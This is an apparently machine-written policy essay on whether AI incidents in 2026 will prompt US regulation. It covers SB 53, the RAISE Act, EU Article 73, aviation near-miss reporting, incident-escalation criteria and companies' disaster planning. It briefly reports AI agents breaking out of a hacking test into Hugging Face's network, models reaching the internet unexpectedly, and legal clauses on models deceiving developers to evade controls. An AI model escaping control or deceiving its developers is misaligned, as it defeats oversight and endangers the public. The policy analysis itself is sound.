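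On 16 November, eighteen days after the first report of the Nvidia spy scandal, which involved a foreign rival, the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials may have had the rule ready, since lawmakers had long complained about chip exports. Even so, the Hugging Face break-in had led to no binding federal rule in nearly five months. The difference suggests, as Pearl Harbor did, that governments find it easier to act against an enemy than against their own industry.

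AI still has the public's attention. In five national polls in 2026, 55 to 77 per cent of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). At the start of December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least a million dollars. It modelled itself on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals.

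### Have the incidents worked?

People who think so can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted valuable work and that lawmakers wrote bills that name the break-in. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that she is more hopeful about federal rules than she was a year ago, because the public is more engaged and states are passing laws. Her second reason has little to do with the incidents, since governors had signed the main state laws on frontier AI before the break-in began.

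Others think AI incidents have so far produced only promises. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI rules, argues that the public should not have to rely on a company choosing to disclose that a model has escaped a test. He notes that OpenAI decided whether and when outside researchers could examine the break-in. He wants mandatory reporting, guaranteed access for auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests.

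Carson slightly overstates the gap, because California's SB 53 already makes developers report critical safety incidents. But a loss of control generally counts only if someone dies or is injured, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. The reports go to a state office, not to the public.

"Only voluntary steps" accurately describes the federal record up to early December 2026, apart from the brief order against Anthropic. But it may be too early to judge the theory by that record. Congress passed the drug law of 1938 about nine months after the poisonings began, and the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Both times, a bill or a long debate was already under way, as several are now.

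A veto is the larger obstacle, because the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override one, even if no Democrat defected. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules, and welcomes that. WilmerHale suggest that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and widen the range of measures lawmakers feel able to pass.

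Anyone who says it is too early to tell should give a date for judging, or that answer can excuse any result. Seventeen months after the break-in is December 2027. If Congress has not sent the president binding rules for frontier AI by then, the 2026 incidents will have prompted less action from Congress than an oil spill that killed no one. If it has sent him rules and he has vetoed them, the incidents will have moved Congress, and people who argue that disasters lead to regulation will have to explain why the president was not persuaded.

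## What can be prepared before a disaster?

If a disaster struck before December 2027, Congress would have little time to write anything new. After past disasters, legislators mostly chose among existing proposals, so the quality of those proposals matters even to people who think it wrong to hope for a policy window. Preparation also includes less visible work, such as making sure that officials hear of an incident and can tell whether it is serious.

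### Laws in a drawer

In April 2008, two officials at the US Treasury, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a ten-page plan, called "Break the Glass", for rescuing the banks if the housing crisis got much worse. Its main proposal was for the government to buy $500 billion of bad mortgage assets. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, and within a week the Treasury had sent Congress a bill based on the same idea. The House at first rejected a revised version, but President Bush signed the law on 3 October, eighteen days after the collapse.

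The Treasury's first text was about three pages long. It asked for $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing how the treasury secretary used the money. Congress removed that clause and added oversight. The law still left the Treasury enough freedom to decide within two weeks to put money directly into the banks, which the April plan had listed as an alternative. The plan seems to have helped more because officials had already thought through the options than because it gave them a text to copy.

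The FRONTIER Act, with its power to suspend a dangerous model, is the closest AI equivalent to "Break the Glass." The most drastic proposal in Congress is the bill to ban superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), it would do this by slowing research, making companies disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries. To turn this plan into a bill, someone would still have to define the research to be slowed, choose an agency and set penalties, and working out these details takes the most time.

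The quickest law to pass would probably make an existing voluntary practice compulsory, as governments did with the nuclear guidelines after Chernobyl. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the White House's existing voluntary system for reviewing new models, which can give the government up to 30 days' early access. A short bill could require every frontier developer to take part. It would also need to let officials block a model that failed the review, because otherwise they would only get advance notice of its release.

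The bill that is most ready when a disaster happens may be a bad one. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in the main budget bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. After they also failed to put a similar clause in the annual defence bill, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, promised to "look for other places" for it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. After a disaster, supporters could sincerely argue that the country needed one national standard. But if Congress passed a weak standard that overrode state laws, Americans would have fewer protections than before the disaster.

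Emergency powers need careful drafting because whoever holds them will use them under pressure. The USA PATRIOT Act showed that expiry dates do little good while a power's main use is secret. It also matters who can extend the power. A 1976 law meant to limit presidential emergencies lets presidents renew them, and they have renewed the one declared over the American hostages in Iran every year since 1979. A power to halt AI development would be safer if it lapsed after, say, ninety days unless Congress voted to continue it, and if the government had to publish each order and its reasons.

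### Who must report what

A government can't use its emergency powers if nobody tells it about the emergency. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on reporting AI incidents. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and a summary of the European deadlines by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

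| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations | The same developers, for models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants |
| What they must report | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, that kills or injures someone; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
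| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | 10 days if the system may have caused a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure |
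| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities |

Under the American laws, harm counts as coming from a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

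By these definitions, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may not have been reportable in California. Nobody died or was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to elicit deception.

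New York nearly had a rule that would have covered the break-in. The version of the RAISE Act that the State Senate passed in 2025 covered certain incidents, such as some kinds of autonomous behaviour by a model, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That comes close to a duty to report near misses. According to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the governor approved a weaker text after pressure from the technology industry. The amendment then replaced the definition of an incident with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it also cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, and that enforcement will not begin until January 2027. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that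 can incur it.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says Article 73 is meant to detect risks early, but the article's four triggers all require something bad to have happened. The largest general-purpose models fall under a separate duty. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. That provision fits the July break-in better than anything in the American laws.

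Reporting will also do little to alert the public. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California will publish annual anonymised totals from January 2027, and New York from 2028. Officials may pass individual reports to other agencies, which is useful, but a confidential report cannot become a focusing event. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone do it again.

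### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

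The crash led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start collecting reports of near misses. Pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the job. Pilots, controllers and others write to NASA, which removes their names and circulates warnings. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

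Countries must also formally investigate serious near misses under a no-blame principle, according to the international aviation rules cited in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, a board independent of the FAA investigates, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a damages suit. Courts and regulators can still punish people, but they have to build their own case.

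AI has no such investigator. An airline cannot choose who examines its wreckage, but OpenAI decided who could examine the July break-in. Neither California nor New York lets an engineer report an honest mistake without fear of punishment. California does forbid companies to retaliate against employees who assess serious risks when they warn of a catastrophic danger, but New York's act has no such protection. AI also has no equivalent of NASA's warnings. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models under test had got onto the internet when they should not have. A prompt warning from one company could have led the other to check its own systems.

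Aviation had some advantages that AI lacks. Two planes that pass fifty metres apart have plainly had a near miss, but experts can disagree about how close the July break-in came to disaster. The no-blame principle also suits a tired pilot's mistake better than a company's decision to skip a safety check to beat a rival. An AI scheme could follow the FAA and protect people who report honest mistakes, while leaving companies liable for reckless decisions. Even American aviation started its system for learning from near misses only after 92 people had died.

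### Which incidents are serious?

Once reports arrive, somebody has to decide which ones need a response. Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination, then applied them to ten real or alleged incidents. An assessor works through eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does it belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
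3. Is it so dangerous that it needs escalation at once, because a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has stolen its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or its developer has lost control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and is the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
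7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems may share?

Depending on the answers, the assessor escalates the incident, sends out an alert, or discards it. For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked which question would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no response.

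The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. At one point, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any one image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so a system that scores each incident separately would miss the pattern. The fourth question allowed Gomez and colleagues to judge the images together and escalate. Even then, no single category of harm met the scale's written description of level 4, so the result depended on their overall judgement.

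Chatbots' effects on mental health were harder still. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no start or end, so an alarm would sound either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which always lose some money to fraud and escalate only when losses exceed an agreed level. That would require companies to measure the same thing continuously. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish different kinds of figures, as occasional research.

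One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. An AI-assisted pandemic could fail the first question for the same reason, perhaps for months, while it spread. The criteria allow for degrees of confidence about AI's role, but a government would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise the existing laws, based on reading them rather than testing them against the ten incidents. Their main complaint is that most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model but be unable to see what the thief does with it. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, a country must report a single case of smallpox. California's SB 53 leaves a wider gap than they suggest. They quote its definition for whistleblowers, under which a stolen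 model counts if it leads to property damage. The definition that governs companies' reports requires death or injury.

They also note that the laws' thresholds are far apart. European rules for banks set thresholds in between, such as 100,000 affected customers, a failure lasting more than 24 hours, or effects in two countries. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network could easily meet thresholds like these long before it killed fifty people.

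The study is more useful as a rehearsal than as proof, because the people who wrote the criteria also scored the incidents, and they scored only ten. A better test would be to have officials who had no part in the design score the same incidents, and to see whether they agree.

### China's general emergency system

China has included AI in its general emergency system. Its revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security alongside risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The system grades emergencies by severity, and the grade helps determine which level of government takes charge.

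This saves time, because officials do not have to invent a chain of command or wait for a new law. But a general system does not supply people who know how to contain a runaway model, and it works only if people report bad news to those above them. After SARS, China built a network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the national health authorities. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, hospitals deferred to local officials instead, and the network failed to give early warning. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might face similar pressure to defer to local officials.

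### The companies' "day after"

Senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

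An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterms and move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster. They also expected serious obstacles. Congress might not understand the technology, a sudden halt to data-centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and anyone can already download capable models. Most security specialists think only better AI can defend against those models. The planners may be right on every point, but each point would also be a convenient argument against strict rules.

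According to Curi, the executives are preparing mainly by racing to educate members of Congress. They know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. In Birkland's account, companies usually lose their head start when a disaster becomes public, and educating Congress beforehand is a way to keep some of it.

AI companies should be included in any investigation of a disaster, since nobody else knows their systems as well. But they would also be among the suspects, and the cause might be hard to establish. In one recent case, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese-made models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Claude Code to help find places to sell it. After a larger attack like this, each company would have good reason to direct attention to another's model.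 Congress would be less able to judge their accounts because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Some of the waiting proposals have company support, including a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which also has backers in both parties. Experts told of the idea have doubted that anyone could turn off every AI system, and a developer cannot switch off a copy running on a stranger's computer. A kill switch might still stop agents that run on a company's own machines, as those in the July break-in did. Legislators could pass such a measure quickly after a disaster and then mistake it for a complete solution.

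A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties can cooperate in a real crisis, as they did over COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crash. In 2008, though, the people who had prepared a plan in advance worked for the government.

### Does preparing mean waiting?

People who want AI rules now have reason to worry that preparing for a policy window may encourage others to wait for one. A legislator who expects to win more after a disaster may refuse a modest deal today, and a company can say it will accept strict rules once there is stronger evidence of danger, without specifying what evidence would be enough.

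A common argument is that policies drafted for use after a disaster can also be used before one, and California's experience supports this. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing the state's first frontier AI bill recommended transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 requires both. California was able to use work from the first bill without waiting for a catastrophe.

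The reply is most convincing for incident reporting. Reports would give officials evidence in ordinary years and, after a disaster, shorten the argument about what had happened. The reply is less convincing for stronger measures, because people who draft only what can pass now will have none ready after a disaster. A bill that can pass today has to satisfy legislators who see no emergency, so its drafters leave out whatever those legislators would reject. The 1933 drug bill did not require safety tests before sale, and Copeland and Chapman had to add them after people had died.

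Drafting the stronger version need not take much away from the campaign for the weaker one, because a few people can do it. Two officials wrote "Break the Glass". Campaigners' time and legislators' attention are scarcer and should go to the bill that has a chance of passing now.

Legislators can also pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Before 2022, thirteen American states had passed abortion bans that would apply if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and several were in force within days of the ruling. An AI law could similarly require a halt to certain training if an independent board found that a model had escaped its developer's control and caused a set amount of damage. A legislator who thinks the evidence is too weak today could vote for that without changing their mind. The vote would also commit them to a definition of strong evidence before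 any disaster occurred.
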